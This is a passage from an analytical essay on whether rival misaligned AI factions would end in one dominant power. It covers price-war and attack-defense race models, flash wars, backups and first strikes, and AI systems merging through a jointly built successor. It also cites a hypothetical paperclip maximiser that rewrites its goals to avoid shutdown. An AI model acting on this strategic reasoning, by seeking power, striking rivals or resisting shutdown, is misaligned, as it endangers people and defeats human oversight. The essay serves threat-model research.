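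The historical percentages depend heavily on when the count starts and stops. All three periods open with a unified state. China's begins in 221 BCE, when the state of Qin finished conquering its rivals. Levine and Modica chose that date because decent records start then, but starting there leaves out centuries of war between Chinese states. Starting in 770 BCE, when the Zhou kings were losing control, would lower China's figure from 72 to about 58 per cent. The Egyptian count stops just as the New Kingdom ends. Including the next four centuries, when rule was mostly divided, would lower Egypt's figure from 87 to about 70 per cent.

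The boundaries of the regions matter too. Levine and Modica treat England as the hegemon of the island of Britain from 1066, although Scotland was an independent kingdom for most of the next six centuries.

Levine and Modica's later study, *Survival of the Weakest* (2022), covers India, China and Europe and is centred on the years 1 to 1550 CE. It lists fifteen historical periods, of which only five were hegemonies. Those five cover about 20 of the 57 centuries in the table, or 35 per cent. The study changes some of their earlier classifications, for example by treating part of the Song dynasty's rule as a balance of power with its northern neighbours rather than a hegemony. The new model also gives a society an advantage when it defends its own land, so the weaker side is no longer always in danger of losing the next unit of land.

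Levine and Modica's revised theory predicts the outcome from the strength of outsiders and the quality of fortifications. It fits fourteen of the fifteen periods, or twelve if they misjudged the outsiders in the two most doubtful cases. But they had to judge the outsiders' strength from patchy population data, and fifteen periods are not many. They also reject the idea that a balance of power is normal, although ten of their fifteen periods are balances of power.

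Other historians and political scientists have found that hegemony is common outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory that states band together to stop any one of them from dominating, which scholars had based mostly on European history. Its eight studies cover systems such as ancient China, the Assyrian Middle East and the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, where one power repeatedly came to dominate. Levine and Modica cite *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), an article by many of the same scholars, as decisive evidence that balances of power are not the norm.

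According to Kaufman and colleagues, resistance often fails because every state would rather leave it to others. A rising power can buy off some opponents and attack the rest one at a time. It may also be unclear which power is the most dangerous, so states trying to bring down an old hegemon help a new one replace it. AI factions could have the same difficulties, although earlier writers on AI conflict expected such factions to unite against a leader.

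Three-way contests can shift suddenly from balance to conquest. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But when one of the three abruptly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race for its holdings. Two of the study's three cases come from Chinese history, and both ended with China reunited under one dynasty.

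These studies support the idea that war between rivals tends to leave one winner, but the hegemonies they count are much weaker than a singleton. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical if one power dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it bordered the Parthian Empire and large German tribes. They also note that an expanding empire meets new opponents at its edges.

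The outcome also depends on how much a conqueror can do with what it captures. Kaufman and colleagues describe a dispute over whether modern conquests yield more than holding them requires, and note that ancient empires varied in how well they turned conquered land into strength. An AI faction might do this very well, because it could load its own software onto captured machines and would not have to win over a population. But a retreating faction could wipe or blow up the machines.

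### Why the stronger side might not stop

Captured resources explain who is likely to win if the fighting continues, but not why it would continue. In the four-unit example, the faction with one unit has only a 5 per cent chance of victory, so it should gladly accept peace if it could keep 6 per cent of the hardware. Its rival would also gain from this deal if it would lose more than 1 per cent of the hardware by finishing the war.

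In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2016) found a reason such a deal might fail. He studied firms that could share a market by keeping prices high. Each firm has a level of financial strength that everyone can see and that changes partly at random. A firm that runs out of strength goes bankrupt and never returns. At any time, a firm can start a price war by setting its prices so low that its rivals lose money, and continue until either it or all its rivals are bankrupt. The stronger a firm is, the more likely it is to survive.

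Suppose two firms share a market worth 1, and a firm at its strongest has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a price war against a rival at its weakest. If both firms are very patient, losses during the war hardly matter to them, so a firm can secure about 0.8 by attacking when it is strongest and its rival weakest. Because strength keeps changing, each firm will have that advantage sooner or later, so each could expect about 0.8 by keeping the peace until then. Those expectations add up to 1.6, more than the market is worth, so peace can't last long enough for both firms to gain the advantage.

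The weaker firm would gladly promise its stronger rival most of the profits for ever, but the stronger firm can foresee that the weaker one would rather fight than pay once it became strong. So the stronger firm attacks while it has the advantage. This is Fearon's commitment problem, though Wiseman notes that a large shift in power can cause a war now even if it will happen gradually rather than suddenly.

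His general condition covers any number of firms. Let *α* be the best chance of surviving a price war that a firm can ever guarantee itself against *n* − 1 rivals. Let *M* be what a sole survivor earns in each period and *C* the most that *n* cooperating firms can earn in total. The condition is

*αM* > *C*/*n*.

Wiseman proved that if this holds for every number of firms from two up to the starting number, and the firms are patient enough, every equilibrium leads quickly to a price war that lasts until at most one firm is left. The last two firms can go bankrupt together, leaving none. Two AI factions could destroy each other in the same way, and premise 2 does not account for this.

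The condition can fail if war does lasting damage. With two firms and *α* = 0.8, the survivor's profit *M* must be more than 62.5 per cent of *C*, so if a war between AI factions permanently destroyed more than 37.5 per cent of what they were fighting over, the condition would fail and they might be able to share. It can also fail if the rivals are worth more together. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms at opposite ends of a market serve different customers and together earn twice what either would alone, so neither has enough to gain from driving the other out.

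This result reverses what economists usually find. In an ordinary repeated game, patience favours cooperation, a kind of result known as a folk theorem. Cheating brings a gain today, but the other players can punish the cheat for a long time afterwards, and patient players care about that. But a bankrupt firm can't punish anyone. Its conqueror keeps the whole market permanently, and the more patient the conqueror is, the less it minds the temporary losses of the war.

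Wiseman found other possible outcomes when the firms are less patient. In one example, two firms cooperate while they are equally strong and fight as soon as one pulls ahead. In another, sharing profits equally fails to keep the peace, but giving 90 per cent to whichever firm is currently stronger can work.

He gives several historical price wars as examples. In the 1820s, two companies competed for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point the better-funded Union Line charged nothing for the trip and gave passengers a free dinner, and its rival eventually collapsed.

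Wiseman says the model applies naturally to countries whose military strength varies over time. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) develops a version for any number of countries, whose military strength also varies partly at random. The countries have complete information, so none bluffs about its strength or misjudges its rivals.

### How newcomers can keep the peace

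The price-war result depends on there being no new competitors. If new firms keep getting the chance to enter the market at a small cost, the established firms have more reason to keep one another in business. A newcomer might risk a price war against one established firm, but it would have much worse odds against five that cut their prices together. Wiseman proved that sufficiently patient firms can then share the market indefinitely, provided there are enough of them to deter newcomers. Any firm that breaks the agreement faces a price war against all the others.

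Wiseman notes that there may be other equilibria with lower prices. A single firm could also keep newcomers out if entering the market were expensive enough.

If powerful new AI systems kept appearing, perhaps because people continued to train them or because copies of existing systems broke away, the established factions would have a reason to stay at peace and defend their position together. That peace would spare people a war, but the factions' agreement to crush newcomers would also apply to any aligned system that people managed to build to challenge them. However, a victor that controlled every advanced chip factory might be able to keep newcomers out without allies.

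### How well the assumptions fit AI factions

It is reasonable to assume patience in systems that want to shape the distant future, such as the maximisers in the battle-royale argument. A system that cared only about finishing its current task, or expected its developers to replace it next year, would have a much shorter time horizon.

Extreme patience also changes what "quickly" means. Wiseman measures the time until one firm is left relative to how much the firms care about delay, so a century of peace is short for a faction that plans a billion years ahead. People could live their whole lives in a stable world with two AI powers before the predicted war broke out.

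A victor could plausibly eliminate a rival permanently if it can delete every copy, but a faction with hidden backups might return. Wiseman mentions a group of American railroads in the 1880s that stayed in the market after going bankrupt. Courts relieved them of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to get more business. If a defeated AI faction could come back like this, its rivals would gain less from attacking it.

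Strength could change fast, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. But Wiseman's model also requires each rival to have a turn at being strong. If one AI faction gained a lead and kept it through its own research, the weaker one would never be strong enough to demand more. The two might then agree on lasting terms that reflected the difference in strength.

Wiseman's argument assumes that nobody can make a binding promise about the future, which may be the assumption that fits AI factions least well. Wiseman says that if firms could commit to future prices, a price war would no longer be inevitable, because a weak firm could credibly promise a strong one a large share permanently. The threat of war would still influence how much each received. AI factions might be able to make such commitments through mutual inspection or a joint successor. But a treaty that only fixed their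 shares would leave two AI powers in place, so peace would not necessarily lead to consolidation.

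## Very fast wars and the advantage of striking first

The wars in Levine and Modica's model and in Wiseman's take many rounds, and in each round the losing side has another chance to recover, find help or offer terms. A war that ended in an afternoon would leave no time for any of this. If AI factions could fight that fast, premise 2 wouldn't depend on a long chain of conquests, because whichever faction struck first might win outright.

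### A race between attack and defense

"The Polarity Problem," a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, treats a very fast war as a race between two AI systems, one of which starts developing before the other. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, while the follower prepares a defense. If the attack comes before the defense is ready, it permanently disables the follower, leaving only one AI power. Otherwise, the attack fails and both remain.

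Their *lag-attack-defense model* uses four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (*T*) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defense.
- *Lag time* (*L*) is how much later the follower's takeoff begins than the leader's.
- *Attack time* (*A*) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defense time* (*D*) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan a defense and put it in place.

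Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after *T* + *A* and the follower's defense is ready after *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore eliminates its rival if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

*A* < *L* + *D*.

If both systems take the same time over takeoff, it could last a week or ten years without changing the winner, because it delays the attack and the defense equally. If the follower's takeoff took a month longer than the leader's, that month would add to the follower's lag.

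Suppose that an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the follower's lag is 51 days. The defense is ready after 101 days, one day too late, so only the leader survives. Now suppose that computing power is scarcer, so attack and defense each take 50 per cent longer while the lag stays the same. The attack takes 150 days, but the defense is ready after 75 + 51 = 126 days, so both systems survive. In this example, any slowdown of more than 2 per cent would save the follower.

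Faster planning has the opposite effect. If attack and defense both took half as long as in the original example, the attack would come after 50 days and the defense after 76, so the leader would win by 26 days instead of one. A leader that could plan an attack in days would have little to fear from a rival that was months behind. But if the rival's lag also halved, the leader would again win only narrowly.

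The leader wins if either the lag or the defense takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to turn guesses about the three times into a minimum probability that one system eliminates the other. In their example, someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defenses of only days, gets a probability of at least 92 per cent. They lean towards such numbers partly because hacking tends to favour the attacker when both sides have invested little, though this may change with more investment.

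Attack time includes planning, so the model doesn't predict how long the fighting would last. A 100-day attack might be 99 days of quiet preparation and one day of fighting.

### When an attack is worth the risk

In this simple version the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each system weigh up the consequences. Let *q* be the leader's estimate of its chance of success, which includes the possibility that the follower has prepared no defense at all. The leader attacks if

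*q* × (value of victory) + (1 − *q*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader, leaving its rival alone is worth 0.5 and a failed attack is worth 0.3. The leader will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above about 29 per cent. If failure is worth 0, perhaps because the rival would stop trading with it, the chance must be above 50 per cent. If failure is worth −1 because the rival would retaliate, it must be above 75 per cent. A leader that put its chance at 92 per cent would attack in all three cases.

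The follower's choice is simpler. It should usually prepare a defense, even if the defense will probably come too late, because permanent defeat is so much worse than using resources to prepare one.

In a fuller version, each system can attack, defend or pursue its other goals. If the leader defends itself, an attack by the follower succeeds only if *L* + *A* < *D*. With the original numbers, the follower would need 151 days to attack a leader that could defend itself in 50. The follower would also be undefended during that time, so it does better to defend itself.

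Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack because they think a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defense. In either case, both systems would survive as enemies. But a leader that has spent its time preparing an attack may have no defense when the follower strikes back, so failure could be much worse for it than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose.

Both systems have more reason to defend if neither knows which is ahead, because a system that might be the follower is less likely to succeed by attacking and more likely to need protection. Additional rivals also discourage attacks. If a leader had an independent 92 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of defeating all five. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks.

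### What the model leaves out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions. The fuller versions drop four of them: that each system has a fixed role, that it acts automatically, that it knows whether it is ahead and that there are only two systems. Four remain:

- An attack certainly succeeds if the defense is unfinished and certainly fails otherwise.
- There is only one round of play.
- Each system chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
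- The systems can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

The single round makes both possible outcomes look more permanent than they might be. A defeated system can't return from a hidden backup, which favours the leader. But a system that survives the first attack is also safe for ever, whereas a real leader could find a new weakness and attack again, and repeated attacks might eventually leave only one survivor.

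The assumption that rules out bargaining matters even more, since the two systems might otherwise agree on terms before the leader was ready to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by citing the commitment problem, since the leader could accept a concession and attack anyway. They acknowledge that the leader might keep a deal if it had enough to gain from trade.

They also explain that they based their picture of war on cybersecurity, which is why one successful attack in their model can destroy an AI system completely and one successful defense can protect it permanently. They think a war between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which their model wouldn't suit. The model would fit a war between two AI factions only as far as each could destroy the other through its software. If the factions also had to fight over power stations and chip factories, the war might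 take much longer.

### Flash wars

AI factions could be fast at making decisions, breaking into computers, or destroying and rebuilding physical things. A faction that is very fast at one would not necessarily be very fast at the others.

Fast decisions could cause a *flash war*, in which automated systems escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. Suppose one faction's security software scans its rival's network for threats. The rival's software treats the scan as a break-in and cuts off the servers it came from. The first faction's software treats this as the start of an attack and shuts down the rival's power controls, so within seconds the two are at war without either having chosen to start one.

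Something similar has happened on stock exchanges, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and can cause a *flash crash*, a sudden plunge in prices. In the best-known case, in 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss within an hour. Exchanges responded to such crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He sees no good way to do the same in a war, where nobody can make all sides pause.

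The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human supervisors may only delay escalation in a very fast war unless there is some way to halt it on every side at once. Competition also makes it harder to slow down. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, in which armed forces hand decisions to machines they don't fully trust because their rivals' machines react faster.

His example of what people contribute is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A simple automatic system would have followed its programming, but Petrov told his superiors that the warning system was malfunctioning, although he put the chance of a real attack at about 50%.

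Flash wars don't require fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war in which neither side had deployed such weapons. In their story, US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, and nobody can say afterwards exactly what caused the war.

These warnings are about people losing control of their machines, so they apply less directly to AI factions. Two AI systems might be able to clear up a misunderstanding by exchanging thousands of messages in a second, much faster than human generals could. They could also reason about a suspicious warning, as Petrov did. The danger would remain if their defenses reacted faster than the parts of them that decided strategy. Like armed forces, factions might build such defenses because a slower reaction could be fatal.

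A flash war could easily turn into a long one. Fast reactions make it more likely that fighting breaks out by accident, which supports premise 1, but they do little to ensure that either side can end it.

### A test of speed in computer networks

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let strangers run their own code on a server. This was a chance to see how quickly attackers could exploit a serious weakness in widely used software. Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

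The defenders had a short head start. The maintainers registered the flaws on 12 October, according to the timeline in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the fixes.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before they were announced, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the following day. Yet Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack at that point. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said it had expected attackers to move much faster. Some of the harm came from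 Japanese banks and airlines taking services offline as a precaution.

A week after the fixes, GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy servers, had counted 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws and confirmed only two successes, both from the same address. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) explains part of the gap by reporting that, after five days, no publicly available attack code worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation.

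Some attackers did better by choosing their targets carefully. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group, observed by researchers on 25 October, that had apparently used AI to help write its tools. The group found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, about 5,000 of which revealed their software version. It narrowed these down to 240 in four countries with a suitable version and took full control of 25. Even then, it had to combine the PHP flaws with another weakness in Linux.

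This group succeeded against about one in ten of the machines it selected, but only about one in 760 of those it initially found. An AI faction that wanted to disable a rival in one strike would need to reach nearly all of the rival's machines, including those with different software. But the attackers in October were people with AI tools, and the defenders had prepared fixes in advance. A faction that found a flaw and kept it secret would face a much less prepared opponent.

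### Fast targeting in a slow war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how AI can aid physical attacks. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. They and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as O'Connor recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). After a month, they had struck 13,000 targets.

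This speed didn't bring a quick victory. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told the White House that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. An interim deal to end the war was unravelling that month, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). In late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory.

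Iran also kept a large arsenal. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* puts its remaining stock at 1,700 ballistic missiles or more. In the same newspaper's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, American officials put its total number of missiles at up to 2,500 but said the exact number was hard to track. Ben Ari's *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran was still well stocked, which the White House disputed.

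Fast targeting also depends on accurate information. On the first day, an attack on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, and press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. An AI faction with an old map of its rival's data centres could similarly strike quickly but hit empty buildings.

The war with Iran is an imperfect guide to what AI factions might do. Maven helped a human-led military choose targets faster, but it didn't control the war or set its aims. American leaders also had to think about voters, and Ben Ari reported that President Trump was holding off new attacks before the midterm elections. An AI faction might face no such pressure, and it could have far more drones. Iran's survival shows only that AI can greatly speed up part of a war without making the whole war short.

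### Could one blow be enough?

A quick victory is easiest to imagine against a faction that runs identical copies of one program on similar machines, because a single hidden flaw could let an attacker disable them all. If the attacker could put captured machines to work at once, each conquest would strengthen it for the next within minutes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that variety among rivals makes a quick victory harder, because an attacker needs more time to prepare for rivals with different weaknesses. Variety within a faction would also slow an attacker.

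A faction that expected an attack would also spread out its copies. Suppose it keeps one copy at each of 1,000 sites, and an attack has a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five copies survive, and the chance that none does is less than 1 per cent. If all the sites share a flaw, they won't fail independently and this protection disappears. Backups that are switched off and disconnected are harder to reach through a network, though an attacker might have corrupted them before the faction stored them.

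A surviving copy of an AI can't run without chips and electricity, so an attacker could win by taking over its rival's data centres and power supplies, without finding every backup. But this could slow the war down, because drones take time to reach their targets and a new chip factory takes years to build. The attacker may also want the machinery intact, which would rule out the quickest attacks. If it destroyed factories that it also depended on, it could take years to recover, even if it won in a day.

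An AI system that struck first might still face retaliation. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which concerns US-China rivalry, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a country's nuclear weapons before the country responded. One reason is that governments can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. An AI faction could isolate its missiles or drones in the same way, but it would have to let them act without new orders if an attack destroyed its headquarters.

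Even a successful attacker might not know it had won. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure it has destroyed every copy of its rival. If any copy survived, there is an 80 per cent chance it would stay silent for the first year to avoid discovery. After a year of silence, the attacker's confidence should rise only to about 92 per cent. It would have to keep searching and guarding its machines, perhaps long after its rival was gone. For premise 2, however, a hidden copy matters only if it could get enough hardware to threaten the victor.

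Doubts like these could prevent the first strike, because a leader that suspects hidden reserves will lower its estimate of success and expect more retaliation if it fails. The follower therefore wants the leader to know that it has reserves but not where they are. It could start up a copy at a site the leader had never found and let the leader see it. But this would reveal one hiding place, and the leader might decide to attack before the follower could prepare more.

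## How rivals could merge by agreement

A faction that finds a first strike too risky still has to coexist with its rival. Both sides would prefer any division inside the bargaining range to war, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it. In a values handshake, the two systems avoid this problem by building a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, handing over everything they own to it and shutting themselves down, so that neither is left to break the deal.

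The essayist Scott Alexander described such a deal in a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*. In his example, a human-built AI that turns everything into paperclips meets an AI that makes thumbtacks, built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

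Alexander argues that rival systems that merge avoid the risk of destruction and don't have to spend resources on weapons. Neither has to fear a victory that leaves it weak enough for a third party to finish off, or a beaten enemy that would rather wreck the universe than lose it. He also sees two advantages over giving each system its own part of the universe. Some matter may make better paperclips and some better thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its best use without trading. A merged system would also be completely united against any third party.

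Dai (2008) made the underlying argument earlier in *trade or merge?*, comparing two AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but introduces *agency costs*, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests. Dai thought AI systems could get the benefits of a merger without these lasting costs by building a successor that wanted what they had agreed on. They would need to check it only once, during construction, which he expected to be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI was running.

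Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. If so, there is reason to expect peace to end in consolidation too, as the convergence claim requires.

### From forecast to handover

The factions first have to agree on how a war would go, which is difficult when both can bluff and keep secrets. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that each side may gain by exaggerating what it could get without a deal. The conditional disclosures that Clifton and DiGiovanni studied could help, but a side that is growing stronger has a reason to drag out the talks. If the terms depend on military strength, both sides may build more weapons just to get better terms. They could avoid this by merging early, on terms based on a forecast of the arms race, though they would then have to agree on that forecast too.

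An agreed forecast still doesn't settle the terms. With the war losses assumed earlier, A could accept anything from 50 to 75 per cent of the hardware, and Alexander's 60-40 mix is only one possible deal. The range also depends on threats. Suppose B builds a weapon that would triple A's losses in a war, from 0.1 to 0.3, without making B any more likely to win. A would now accept as little as 30 per cent, so B can demand more. Factions that expect to merge could therefore still gain by preparing to do terrible damage.

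Next the factions have to build the successor and make sure it will do what they agreed. An appendix to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow its developers' specification can also make it follow a treaty. Nobody can do either today. Misaligned systems exist only because their developers failed at this same problem, so the theory depends on the factions being better at it than the people who made them.

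A faction could also change its own goals instead of building something new. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers will turn it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, so it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and their wishes, expecting to make more paperclips this way than if they shut it down. The rewrite helps only if others can at least partly observe it. Later, the system searches its own code in case its former self hid a mechanism to restore the old goal. A faction would have the same worry about hidden mechanisms in any successor that its rival had helped to write.

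Dai noticed another difficulty with self-modification. Systems that can't physically merge could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they had. But once they had formed two large blocs, no third party would be left to check the last merger, and the process might stop there.

The most obvious opportunity for betrayal is the handover, since a faction that gives up its data centres first may get nothing in return. *AI 2027* solves this by having both sides replace their chips gradually, at about the same rate. Suppose each side has 100 data centres and has handed 30 of them to the successor. If one side then breaks the deal, it must fight with 70 data centres against 130, made up of its rival's 70 and the successor's 60. Secret data centres would also be of little use, because the successor would control most of the infrastructure on both sides and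 could hunt for them.

This protection is weakest at the start. When each side has handed over only five data centres, a traitor has 95 data centres against 105, and a surprise attack could easily make up the difference. *AI 2027* suggests replacing the most important chips first, so that betrayal carries a serious penalty early on.

### Why adding up the goals can fail

Dai's first proposal was that the successor should maximise a weighted average of the two systems' utilities, where a utility is a number for how well an outcome serves a system's goals. The economist John Harsanyi had recommended the same form for combining the interests of a group. If *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are the utilities of A and B, the successor maximises

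*w*ₐ*U*ₐ + *w*ᵦ*U*ᵦ,

where the weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ add up to 1. It seems natural to set the weights at each side's chance of winning a war, but this can go badly wrong.

Suppose each side's utility equals its share of the hardware, A's share is *x*, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The successor maximises

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*.

The weighted total is highest when *x* is 1, so A gets everything. Each unit of hardware that moves from B to A adds 0.6 to the total and subtracts only 0.4. B would have done better to fight, since war was worth 0.25 to it. Changing the weights doesn't help. Any weight on A above one half gives A everything, and at exactly one half the successor is indifferent between divisions.

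The problem goes away if each side gets less and less from additional hardware. If a share *x* is worth √*x*, the successor maximises 0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*). The best division satisfies

*x*/(1 − *x*) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25,

which gives A about 69 per cent and B about 31.

Critch suggests that parties with goals of the first kind could get the same effect by adjusting their utilities very slightly. If they replaced *x* with *x* to the power 0.99, weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would produce a 60-40 division. But the division would be extremely sensitive to the weights. Changing them to 0.502 and 0.498 would give A 69 per cent.

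Dai found a problem with his first proposal less than two months after making it. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one system wants paperclips and the other staples, and each gets a utility of 1 if its product fills at least 60 per cent of the universe and 0 otherwise. An even split gives both a utility of 0. A successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The system with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

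Dai's two systems need a successor that chooses between paperclips and staples by lottery. With equal odds, each system has nearly a 50 per cent chance of complete success. But a standard utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to the better of its possible outcomes, so the successor wouldn't hold one. Dai took this to mean that two rational systems might agree only to an "irrational" successor. A simpler solution is to build the lottery into the successor's design. It could draw a random number as soon as it controlled both sides' resources, then act as an ordinary maximiser of the winning goal. Critch's model allows for such a draw at the start. This also prevents the losing system from fighting the result, because the successor would already control its resources.

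Whether a lottery is better than a division depends on how each side values its share. The table compares what the two sides would get from a 60-40 division, a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of everything, and a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Value of a share *x* | 60-40 division | 60-40 lottery | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 1, B 0 |
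| √*x* | A 0.77, B 0.63 | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.83, B 0.55 |
| *x*² | A 0.36, B 0.16 | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 1, B 0 |

Factions with all-or-nothing goals do better with the lottery, and cautious factions do better with a division. The result of a lottery would be much like one side winning a war, with only one of the two goals surviving, but without the destruction.

The mathematician John Nash proposed another way to choose in 1950. His rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. If utility equals the share, and war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B as before, the rule maximises

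(*x* − 0.5)(0.75 − *x*).

Nash's rule gives 62.5 per cent to A and 37.5 per cent to B, which leaves each 0.125 better off than it would be in a war. The rule never gives a side less than it could get by fighting, and the result doesn't depend on the units each side uses to measure its utility. With a weighted sum, a faction could double all its utilities and in effect double its weight. In the square-root example, doing this would raise A's share from 69 to 90 per cent.

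The factions don't have to adopt Nash's rule, though. A would prefer any rule that gave it 70 per cent, and B would prefer one that gave it 45, so their dispute over demands could become a dispute over which rule to use.

### When the two sides expect different things

Two factions may also disagree about facts. Dai gave the example of two AI systems that find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 to them, and the contents are worth 3. Each system is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its guess, which is more than 2, so it would try. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from it, and leave the safe shut. The two systems would therefore rather stay separate.

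Critch worked out what a joint machine should do instead. He looked for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, all of it at 30 and none of it at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour, but a robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests can't carry it out.

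Critch proved that every Pareto optimal policy follows two rules. The machine must use each side's own beliefs to judge what is good for that side. It must also multiply each side's weight by the probability that side gave to what the machine has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she has nine times his influence and gets the cake.

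Small differences in accuracy build up over time. If A gave a 60 per cent chance to each of ten independent events that happened, and B gave each 50 per cent, equal starting weights would become about 86 per cent for A and 14 per cent for B. A merger could therefore begin as an equal partnership and end up serving one side almost completely, without either side breaking the agreement. Both would willingly sign because each would expect its own weight to grow.

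The result assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Two AI systems that could share all their data might instead come to hold the same beliefs. In that case the weights would never change, and Critch's rule would become Harsanyi's ordinary weighted sum. Critch suggests that if only one side had useful data, the other might give up some influence over the machine in exchange for that data.

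His theorem also doesn't determine what the initial weights should be. A machine that serves A and ignores B is Pareto optimal too, since any change would be worse for A. The theorem describes a merger that wastes nothing, but the two sides still have to do the hard bargaining over the weights beforehand.

### Could real AI systems do this?

The mathematics assumes that each system has a utility function that it can write down and combine with another. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their goals aren't written anywhere in their code. Supporters of the idea reply that the systems wouldn't need a formula. The systems might find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and combine the results, or they might negotiate a compromise in words and train a successor to pursue it. The second method seems more realistic, but it is much less precise, because two systems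 that can't measure their own goals will find it hard to tell whether a successor gives one of them 50 per cent of the weight or 60.

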